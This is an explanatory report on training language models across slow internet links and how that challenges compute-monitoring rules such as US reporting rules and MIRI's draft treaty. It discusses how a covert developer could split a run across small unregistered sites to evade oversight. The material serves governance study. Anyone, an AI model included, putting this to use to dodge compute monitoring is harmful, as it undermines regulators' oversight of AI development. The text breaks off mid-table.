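# Decentralised training over the internet and the limits of compute monitoring

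## Why connection speed matters to training and to those who monitor it

Compute monitoring is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) development through the chips it needs. A government or an international body registers the chips, tracks where they go or inspects the work they do. The approach suits AI because the companies that train the largest models gather their chips in a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Decentralised training doesn't need such a data centre, because many independent owners connect their chips over the internet to train one model together.

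Several rules and proposals use connection speed as one criterion for deciding which groups of chips to monitor. Chips linked only by home or office internet connections can therefore be excluded, however many there are. The technical argument for excluding them is that chips training a model together must exchange far more data than an ordinary connection can carry. Whether that is still true, and for whom, depends on how training works.

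### How many chips train one model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The computer takes a batch of text, the model predicts each next token (a word or word fragment), and the computer calculates from the errors how each parameter should change. This list of changes, one for every parameter, is called the gradient. The computer applies it and repeats the process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

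A single chip is far too slow to train an advanced model. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) noted that even the advanced models of that time often needed hundreds of servers and would have taken years to train on one device. Developers therefore divide the work, most commonly by data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and receives its own share of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient from its share, the system averages the gradients, and all replicas apply the same average, so they are identical again for the next batch.

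One central machine, a parameter server, can do the averaging, but its connection then limits the whole system. The usual alternative is an "all-reduce", in which each machine averages one slice of the gradient and passes the result to the rest. This spreads the load evenly but makes every machine wait for the slowest one. Diskin and colleagues observed that a single participant with a poor connection can cut the training speed of such systems by orders of magnitude.

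Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. One machine holds the first layers of the network, another holds the next layers, and so on. Intermediate results travel forward along the chain and gradients travel back, so the machines are in contact throughout each batch. Developers use this method when a model is too large for one machine's memory. It also favours large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the arithmetic inside each one, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time on communication. The largest runs combine the two methods, with pipelines inside each replica and data parallelism between replicas.

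In both arrangements, a chip sits idle while it waits for data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange afterwards takes 1 second. The chips are then idle 20% of the time, which already wastes a lot of expensive hardware. Over the public internet, the same exchange might take 60 seconds, and the chips would do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

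This is why data centres spend so much on their internal networks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that connections of 400 gigabits (billion bits) per second or more are standard there, compared with perhaps 100 megabits (million bits) per second on a consumer line, a ratio of 4,000 to one. Rahman adds that putting the chips in one place lets staff maintain them all on one site, and that chips that share memory cope better when some break down.

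### What happens over an ordinary internet connection

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, has worked out how badly plain data parallelism would fare over the internet. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, and 14.8 trillion divided by 63 million gives roughly 235,000 updates. For each update a participant has to send its own gradient and receive the average. With 32 bits for each number, the data to move comes to

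2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.

Consumers can typically upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At that speed 43 trillion bits take some 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days, and 235,000 exchanges of 8 days each add up to around 5,000 years. The same formula gives very different answers for other connections:

| Connection | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps, typical home upload | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
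| 1 Gbit/s, a very fast home or office line | 12 hours | about 320 years |
| 400 Gbit/s, one data-centre link | 107 seconds | about 10 months |

The times cover only transmission, not computing. The real exchange in a data centre is also much quicker than the bottom row suggests, because a replica of this size occupies many machines, each with its own link. Home connections usually download faster than they upload, but even if downloads took no time, the run would take about 2,500 years.

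Epoch AI also calculates how large a model can be if the waiting time is fixed. If participants will tolerate ten minutes per exchange, a 60 Mbps connection can move 60 million × 600 = 36 billion bits. Split equally between sending and receiving, that is 18 billion bits each way, enough for about 560 million parameters at 32 bits each. Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million. DeepSeek-V3 is more than a thousand times larger. Ten minutes is also a generous limit, because a run with as many updates as DeepSeek-V3's would need four and a half years for the exchanges alone.

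Both calculations assume that the replicas synchronise after every batch and send every number in full. Researchers have found ways to relax both assumptions, by letting replicas work alone for many batches and by compressing what they send. The 5,000-year figure therefore indicates the size of the obstacle and is not a forecast of how long such a run would take today.

### What a monitor watches

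Compute monitoring benefits from these calculations, though it did not originate from them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the monitor's task into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory into registered facilities, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that registered facilities do nothing forbidden.

Concentration makes compute easier to monitor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. The chips are then installed in buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Kryś and colleagues put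 the power demand of the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Once the chips are inside a registered building, an inspector can check their workloads or, as a last resort, have the operator cut the power from a single point.

Developers centralise training for efficiency rather than to help monitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", because training methods that need little communication may make it feasible to train over typical internet connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips as well as data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to act as one.

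Monitoring proposals also rely on two kinds of threshold. A run threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds and reporting requirements now in force apply to training compute. A cluster threshold sets how large or fast a group of chips may be before its owner has to register it. Even a slow cluster can exceed a run threshold if it runs for long enough.

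A run threshold alone is little help to a monitor in finding training runs, because a run is a computation that outsiders cannot see. The monitor has to rely on the developer's honesty or know where the hardware is, and a cluster threshold is meant to provide that knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can proceed safely, combines the two kinds of threshold in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, put those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under oversight, and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

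An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Real training reaches only part of that peak. At 30%, the share that Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days but would need more than six years to reach 10^24. The draft's explanatory text similarly concludes that undeclared chips could feasibly reach the lower threshold, but that reaching the prohibited one would be "somewhat impractical".

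That reasoning holds for a single group of 16 chips. Someone who owns many such groups, each too small to register, would reach the run threshold sooner if the groups could train one model together. How much sooner depends on how much computing power the connections between them waste. If the waste is close to total, as in the 5,000-year example, a monitor can treat each small group as separate and harmless. If it is modest, keeping each group below the cluster threshold no longer prevents the owner from reaching the run threshold. Some rules try to count connected sites together. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains one such rule, an American export rule in force since 19 November 2026 that adds up the chips in "linked data centers".

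### Who would train across several sites

In its broad sense, distributed training is any run split over several sites, whoever owns them. Kryś and colleagues propose a narrower usage because they find that policy discussions often conflate two different situations. They reserve "distributed" for training across distant pools of chips under a central coordinator, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They reserve "decentralised" for training on chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents.

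A large company spreads training across its own data centres mainly because it is difficult to find enough electricity for the biggest runs in one place. It might connect the sites with the unused optical cable ("dark fibre") that already lies under much of the United States. Sevilla and Troynikov, whose work Rahman summarises, examined an illustrative network of 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and a combined demand of 10 gigawatts. Such a network is not especially troubling for a monitor, because the sites are still large and the owner is known. The links are also much faster than a household line, so an exemption for slow connections would hardly apply to them.

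Diskin and colleagues describe volunteer networks whose machines range from servers to smartphones, and whose participants rely on unreliable household internet and come and go as they please. Older volunteer projects could tolerate these conditions when the work split into independent pieces. In MLC@Home, for example, volunteers trained many small models separately and never had to communicate with one another. Volunteers training a single shared model do have to communicate. A true peer-to-peer network would be difficult to regulate because it would have no operator to whom an authority could send an order, and it would keep running if some of its members dropped out. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised in this sense, although several start-ups were aiming for it.

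The covert developer wants to train above a run threshold without the monitor's knowledge. Rahman describes a well-resourced organisation that keeps each of its sites below the registration size and does not report the model. Kryś and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a customer splits one run between several cloud providers. They call this "compute structuring", and it resembles splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. By their definitions, the covert developer is doing distributed training because one party is in charge, but the sites are small and the connections may be ordinary, as in a volunteer network.

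Evidence about one of these groups can mislead when applied to another. A volunteer project may stay small because it cannot recruit enough owners of good chips, but an organisation that can buy chips doesn't have that problem. A technology company may train successfully across several states over dedicated fibre, but that tells us little about training at 100 Mbps. Developers now train in huge buildings, which doesn't settle how they would train under restrictions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, large runs will probably stay in a few big data centres as long as nobody restricts them, but violators would probably spread out and hide if an agreement prohibited such runs. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring.

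Should monitoring exempt chips joined only by internet-grade links, from about 10 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s? An exemption would spare volunteers and owners of small machines much paperwork, and it would let monitors concentrate on the facilities they can find. But a covert developer would then know exactly which kind of connection to use to avoid monitoring.

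## Which rules leave out slowly connected chips

Few legal texts explicitly exempt slow connections. They define which clusters count, and they don't cover chips outside that definition. If a cluster must meet every condition on a list, and one condition is fast links, then slow links exclude it. If any one condition is enough, a cluster with slow links may still count by meeting another. The American reporting rules require every condition, while MIRI's draft agreement requires only one and so leaves out much less.

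### American reporting rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined the term, a cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected (directly or through other machines) by data-centre links of more than 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training (Federal Register, 2023).

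About 100,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, but the order didn't specify a number format. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a strict reader might have counted 50,000 chips as enough.

An owner could stay outside this definition even with fast links. Suppose a company put 75,000 H100s in each of two buildings and joined them with the fastest fibre available. Neither building would have reached the limit, counted in 16-bit operations, and the definition gave no way to add the two together. A separate clause would still have required the company to report any model it trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. At 30% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about 39 days for such a run, so the two thresholds covered much the same developers.

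In another clause, Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim definition covered only models that met both thresholds, meaning they took more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster of the kind just described. A model trained across several smaller data centres would not have met the definition, however large the training run was.

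In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed permanent reporting requirements (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second, but it raised the required link speed to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines stand in one data centre. Owners would count speed "without sparsity", which excludes a shortcut that can double a chip's advertised speed.

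Without the single-building condition, two sites with a fast enough link between them might have counted as one cluster. But the higher link speed would have excluded a large facility whose machines exchanged data at 200 Gbit/s, which the order had covered. Neither change affected chips on ordinary internet connections, since even 100 Gbit/s is a hundred times faster than a very good office line.

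BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Each firm would have notified BIS every quarter of any qualifying run or cluster it planned within six months, and then had 30 days to answer questions. BIS justified this mainly by the defence industry's need for reliable and secure AI models. The officials wanted information about a handful of very large facilities, so the link speeds they chose do not show that they judged slower networks harmless. BIS had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it.

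### MIRI's definition of a covered cluster

MIRI's draft starts from a size more than 6,000 times smaller. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these tests:

- they are physically co-located;
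- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The co-location test applies even to chips with no connection between them. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, 24 chips in total. Two such servers would be allowed, because their 16 chips reach the limit but don't exceed it. Some products are covered clusters on their own, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 newer chips. The definition gives no distance for co-location, so it isn't clear whether chips in two neighbouring buildings count as co-located.

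The bandwidth test is ambiguous. Read literally, it could cover many slow connections added together, since 300 machines that each send 100 Mbit/s send 30 Gbit/s in total. But the accompanying notes justify the figure of 25 Gbit/s by comparing it with a single internet connection. The test was probably meant to cover the links within one installation, in which case machines on home or office lines would not meet it.

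The joint-workload test has no minimum connection speed. Chips in a thousand separate flats, connected at 10 Mbps, become a covered cluster when they train one model together, provided that their combined computing speed exceeds that of 16 H100s. The test also covers volunteer networks. The limit was meant to be one that ordinary people would not break by accident. The owner of a single gaming computer is far below it, but she could become part of a covered cluster by joining a volunteer project.

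| Text | Minimum size | Link speed | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s | over 100 Gbit/s | size, speed and a single data centre all required |
| BIS proposal | more than 10^20 operations per second | over 300 Gbit/s | size and speed both required |
| MIRI draft | more than 16 H100s | over 25 Gbit/s in total | size, plus co-location, speed or joint work |

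### Why 16 chips and 25 Gbit/s

MIRI's authors chose 16 chips to fit their run thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their peak speed, which they describe as "realistic but optimistic". The 16 chips then perform

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second,

and reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. (The previous section's longer times assume 16-bit numbers and 30% of peak speed.) The authors rely on the two years to discourage anyone from attempting the prohibited amount, but a hundred such groups that cooperated without any loss would need only 7.3 days.

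The remaining reasons are practical. In mid-2025 a set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so very few individuals owned one. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The same notes, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, rate sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and sites with 10,000 as probably easy. They list sites with 1,000 as uncertain and predict real difficulty below 100, so they predict that even a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce.

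A footnote to the treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that the limit of 16 is twice what the book treats as clearly safe, though probably still safe for some time. The notes mention eight chips as a possible later limit. Under the draft agreement, the director of the technical body that administers it could change the limit on cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council approved it.

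The drafters looked for a bandwidth figure above what people have at home and below what developers use. They describe 25 Gbit/s as faster than internet connections outside data centres. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post about a later study of the problem, adds that the figure is slower than the links between AI machines. The drafters also wanted it to be strict enough to prevent unmonitored groups from jointly training a dangerous model, at a time when experts considered consumer connections too slow to be practical for training.

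At 25 Gbit/s, each exchange in the previous section's DeepSeek-V3 example would take about 29 minutes, and all of them together would take nearly 13 years. Even the fastest permitted connection would therefore be too slow to train a model of that size in the standard way. The drafters picked a speed that separates homes from data centres. It is also the speed below which training becomes impractical, but only as long as developers have to send every number after every batch.

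### Forbidden but hard to detect

MIRI's draft prohibits covert training over slow links. Under its joint-workload test, the participating chips count as a covered cluster, which has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries that join the agreement also promise not to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape this requirement. Smaller stockpiles may stay unmonitored only if nobody networks them into a covered cluster, moves them from site to site to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP applies wherever the chips are.

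A covert developer with a hundred sites of 16 H100s would therefore violate the agreement several times over, but this would be hard to prove. Inspectors can check co-location by counting the chips in a building, and bandwidth by examining the network equipment. To apply the joint-workload test, they need to know what the chips are computing and which other chips are involved, and they have no routine access to sites below the limit. If they did find one of the hundred sites, they would see a legal number of chips on an ordinary internet connection.

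MIRI makes the same point in its blog post. Distributed training "was already forbidden", but an evader could secretly collect thousands of chips in groups below the limit and, if a monitor discovered one group, deny doing anything prohibited. The post calls this "a sort of loophole", which could mislead readers into expecting a gap in the legal wording. MIRI responded by adding a limit on a cluster's total memory, which lowered the number of chips a site could hold before its owner had to register it.

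A small registration limit is useful because inspectors can identify some violations without knowing what the chips are doing. Possessing 24 unregistered H100s in one building is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds them doesn't have to prove that anyone trained anything. For a network of smaller sites, the inspector has to prove that the sites are connected. The draft leaves out slowly connected chips in the sense that their owners don't have to tell anyone the chips exist, even though the owners are forbidden to train together.

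### Laws that count the whole run

Laws in the European Union, California and New York avoid the problem of defining a cluster by basing their thresholds on the total compute used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also counts later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure as California. None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are or how fast their connections are, so a developer who divides a run among a hundred sites has to count the compute used at all of them.

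Slow links give the developer no advantage in this calculation. Time that chips spend waiting for data doesn't count, because idle chips perform no operations. If distributed training is less effective and the developer compensates with extra training, the additional operations count towards the legal threshold, so a distributed run would reach it with a weaker model than a run in one data centre.

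Like any threshold on training runs, these depend on the developer's honesty. The AI Act requires the provider of a model above the threshold to notify the European Commission, but its obligations concern models placed on the European market and might never apply to someone who secretly trained a model for private use.

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require owners to register clusters of AI chips as such. Trump's revocation ended the American reporting duty, and MIRI's agreement is only a proposal. The American rule on linked data centres comes closest, but it is an export control aimed at remote access, not a general register. Only a future register could therefore exempt chips with slow links, since even owners of chips with fast links don't have to register them now.

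### What happened when export controls used link speed

American officials have already tried using connection speed as a criterion for individual chips. In October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, it covered only chips able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (4,800 Gbit/s) with other chips, not counting memory chips. The rule also set a minimum for computing performance, and it covered a chip only if the chip met both minimums. Biden's order a year later likewise covered only clusters that met all of its conditions.

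Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market around the link-speed limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The sales were legal. BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it removed link speed from the criteria.

The new version, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), relies on measures of computing power. One is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and MIRI uses the same measure to define its H100-equivalent. Another is performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reports that the rule also covered chips scoring between 2,400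 and 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6. BIS said it wanted to control chips below the 2022 limits that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

Performance density also addressed a form of splitting. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, BIS worried that buyers could get around a per-chip limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A covert developer who replaces one large cluster with many small ones uses the same idea.

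Splitting a job across clusters is a weakness of any size limit, whether or not the rule also has a condition on link speed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses proposals to monitor foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power from cloud companies. Several experts in the paper's working group noted that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. A tenfold cut would lower the threshold in Biden's order to about 10,000 H100s, and monitors can probably still find clusters of that size. The same cut would lower the threshold in MIRI's draft to one or two chips, and registration would start to affect the individuals the draft was meant to leave alone.

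The export-control episode is good evidence that when officials publish a limit on link speed and a lot of money depends on it, companies will build products just below it. Officials may then find that the slower product does nearly the same job. The episode is most relevant to rules that exclude hardware solely because its link is slow. Even under those rules, the pressure to redesign depends on how heavy a burden the rule imposes. BIS's reporting proposal would have required some paperwork from its respondents, while the export controls closed off a large market.

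The comparison is weaker for MIRI's draft. Nvidia's slower chips were legal, so the company could sell them openly, and BIS could see this and change the rule within about a year. A developer who secretly joined small sites would be breaking the agreement from the start, and the monitor might not learn that the limit had failed. The drop in speed is also much larger. Nvidia only had to bring its links below 4,800 Gbit/s, whereas a connection within MIRI's bandwidth limit is at least 190 times slower than that, and a 100 Mbps home line is 48,000 times slower. Buyers could also still install the redesigned chips side by side in one data centre, so the episode is not evidence of whether developers can train a model across distant sites.

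## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

Researchers can measure how limiting communication to suit slow links affects model quality by training the same model twice, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with replicas that rarely exchange data. In most such experiments, they calculate how much bandwidth the second method would need instead of running it over a slow connection. The quality comparison is still sound, because what a model learns depends on what the replicas exchange and how often, not on the speed of the connection.

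### Local SGD and DiLoCo

The simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters after every batch. In local SGD, each replica applies this rule on its own for several batches. The replicas then average their parameters and continue from the average. The idea is decades old. McMahan and colleagues used it in 2017 to train models on mobile devices without collecting their owners' data, and Sebastian Stich's *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) studied it as a way to reduce communication.

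Local SGD computes something different from ordinary training. Once a replica has taken a step on its own, it computes gradients for parameters that no other replica has, and the copies drift apart. Averaging them tends to work if they started from the same point and haven't drifted far, because models with parameters between theirs are then about as good as the originals. It wasn't clear how much drift was too much. Ortiz and colleagues reported in 2021 that local SGD had difficulties in large-scale image recognition, for instance with 16 or more replicas.

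Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, applied the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication" training. One round works as follows:

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains alone on its own share of the data for H batches, called inner steps, and ends with its own parameters, θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the standard update rule for language models.
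3. The workers calculate how far each of them has moved, θ − θᵢ, and average these differences. The average is the "outer gradient", Δ.
4. The system uses Δ to update the shared parameters in a single outer step, and the next round begins.

If the outer step simply subtracted Δ, the new shared parameters would be the average of the workers' parameters, as in local SGD. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of earlier rounds. With their settings, the update is

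v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new).

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08, and plain averaging would give 0.92. In the first round, when v_old is zero, DiLoCo subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072) ≈ 0.106 and arrives at 0.894, moving the parameter further in their shared direction than either worker did.

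The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and 64,000 steps. If a worker sends and receives every parameter as a 32-bit number, one exchange takes

2 × 150 million × 32 bits = 9.6 billion bits,

or 1.2 gigabytes. On a 60 Mbps connection this lasts 160 seconds. Exchanging after every step would move 77 terabytes and take 119 days. With H = 500 there are only 128 exchanges, which move 154 gigabytes and take less than six hours.

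### What the first experiments found

Douillard and colleagues trained eight workers in this way, starting from a model that had already been through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
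|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many updates | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With the same compute and time, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But a developer who could wait eight times as long would get a better model from the same compute by making more updates one after another. Douillard and colleagues list this loss of compute and data efficiency among the method's limitations.

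How often the workers communicated had little effect on the results. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 inner steps than with 50. When the researchers randomly discarded half of the workers' updates, perplexity rose by 2.1%, which suggests that the method can work over unreliable connections.

Adding workers helped much less. In this test each worker did a fixed number of steps, so 64 workers used eight times as much compute as 8 workers, yet perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model also had only 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

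### Spreading the traffic out

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data but not the peak. At the end of every round, the workers send the whole model at once and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and staggers their exchanges. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the workers exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250, so each exchange is half the size.

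The workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives a few steps later, they blend it with their own version, which they have kept training. The researchers also shortened each transmitted number to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size. Each worker still adds up the numbers it receives at 32-bit precision, so that rounding errors don't accumulate.

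Researchers trained models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters with two replicas and found that quality was similar to ordinary training. In their simulations of training models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to keep chips busy 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. They only simulated the larger models in this range. The required bandwidth hardly grew with model size, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange.

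Links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s are still faster than most home and office lines, and overlapping helps less on slower connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of overlapping by itself, without the fragments or the 4-bit numbers. With five steps of overlap, the share of time the chips were busy stayed at 36% at 100 Mbit/s and rose from 53% to 54% at 200 Mbit/s.

If chips that exchange every 100 steps are busy 36% of the time, each exchange lasts as long as about 178 steps of computing, so hiding five of them makes almost no difference. Longer overlaps would hide more, but they make the model worse because workers receive out-of-date updates. Even with a five-step overlap, training broke down after about 900 steps in one of these tests, in which the researchers kept DiLoCo's usual settings for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that Streaming DiLoCo is probably stable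 because it exchanges the model in fragments.

### Sending fewer and shorter numbers

On a slow connection, the remaining option is to send less. Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both introduce errors, which researchers reduce with error feedback, in which each replica stores the part of its update that it didn't send and adds it to the next one. If a parameter should change by 0.02 every round but the replica sends only changes of at least 0.05, the parameter would never change without error feedback. With it, the replica has 0.04 stored after two rounds and sends 0.06 in the third.

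Quantisation has a fairly sharp limit. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model at Google. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, the error measure that training tries to minimise, by only 0.09%. The loss was 32% higher with 2 bits and 83% higher with 1 bit, both of which the team judged unacceptable. But the team used simple rounding, and thought more advanced compression might do better.

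SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with sparsification and lower-precision numbers. Covenant-72B, a public training run for a model with 72 billion parameters, uses it. Epoch AI estimates that a project already sending 8-bit numbers could train a model eight times larger on the same connection if it switched to 4 bits, halving the data per number, and sent only a quarter of the numbers.

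This estimate doesn't include the bits needed to tell the receiver which quarter it is getting. The values take 1 bit per parameter on average (a quarter of 4 bits). If the chosen positions follow no pattern, identifying them takes at least another 0.8 bits per parameter, so the saving is a factor of about 4.4. The replicas can avoid sending the positions by agreeing on a random quarter in advance, but then they can't choose the largest changes.

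The two basic measures greatly reduce the 5,000 years of transmission time in the example of training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections. With 500 inner steps per exchange, 235,000 exchanges become 470, and the time falls to about 11 years. Using 4 bits instead of 32 reduces it to 16 months, or 29 days on a 1 Gbit/s line. The calculation shows that the connection could carry the data. But DeepSeek-V3 is about 67 times as large as the largest model in the controlled comparisons described here, so it remains unclear how good the resulting model would be.

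### Dividing the model between sites

In all these methods, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. AdamW keeps three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, or 12 bytes. A site with 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, has 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. That is enough for about 107 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. Individual volunteers with gaming computers are limited to far smaller models.

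Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit, but the sites have to communicate during every batch instead of working alone for hundreds of steps. Ryabinin and colleagues still considered pipelines practical over slow links in 2023, because they lose less time to communication as models grow. In their system, SWARM, the computers reroute work when one of them fails or falls behind.

Pluralis Research, a start-up, made the messages between computers up to 100 times smaller. In its Protocol Models, the layers can only produce intermediate results that fit a compact format. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

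### Training without waiting

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every replica wait for the slowest one, as an ordinary all-reduce does. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, removes this dependence. Each "learner", a group of chips that holds a full replica of the model, trains continuously, and a central program called the syncer collects its updates in the background.

The model is divided into 24 fragments, and the syncer handles one at each step. It can proceed with an update from only one learner but waits briefly for others if there is time. It then combines the updates, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the new fragment. A learner that misses a round catches up later.

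The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, both with its own method, using eight learners, and with ordinary training. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% with ordinary training. The team describes such results as equal, which is reasonable for text, but Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on images at all three sizes, by as much as two percentage points. With 16 learners instead of eight, the 2-billion-parameter model's image score fell from 37.6% to 33.6%, while its text score hardly changed.

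The team also simulated frequent hardware failures. With 1.2 million simulated chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners still used 88% of the available computing time productively, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without its failed chips. Test scores hardly changed. This tolerance of failure would also help a covert developer keep a run going after losing a site to an inspection.

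The simulated bandwidth requirements reach the speeds of ordinary internet connections. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calculated them for a model with 5 billion parameters spread over eight data centres. The figures are in Gbit/s, for chips that are busy 50% or 90% of the time:

| Method | 1-second steps, 50% | 1-second steps, 90% | 5-second steps, 50% | 5-second steps, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
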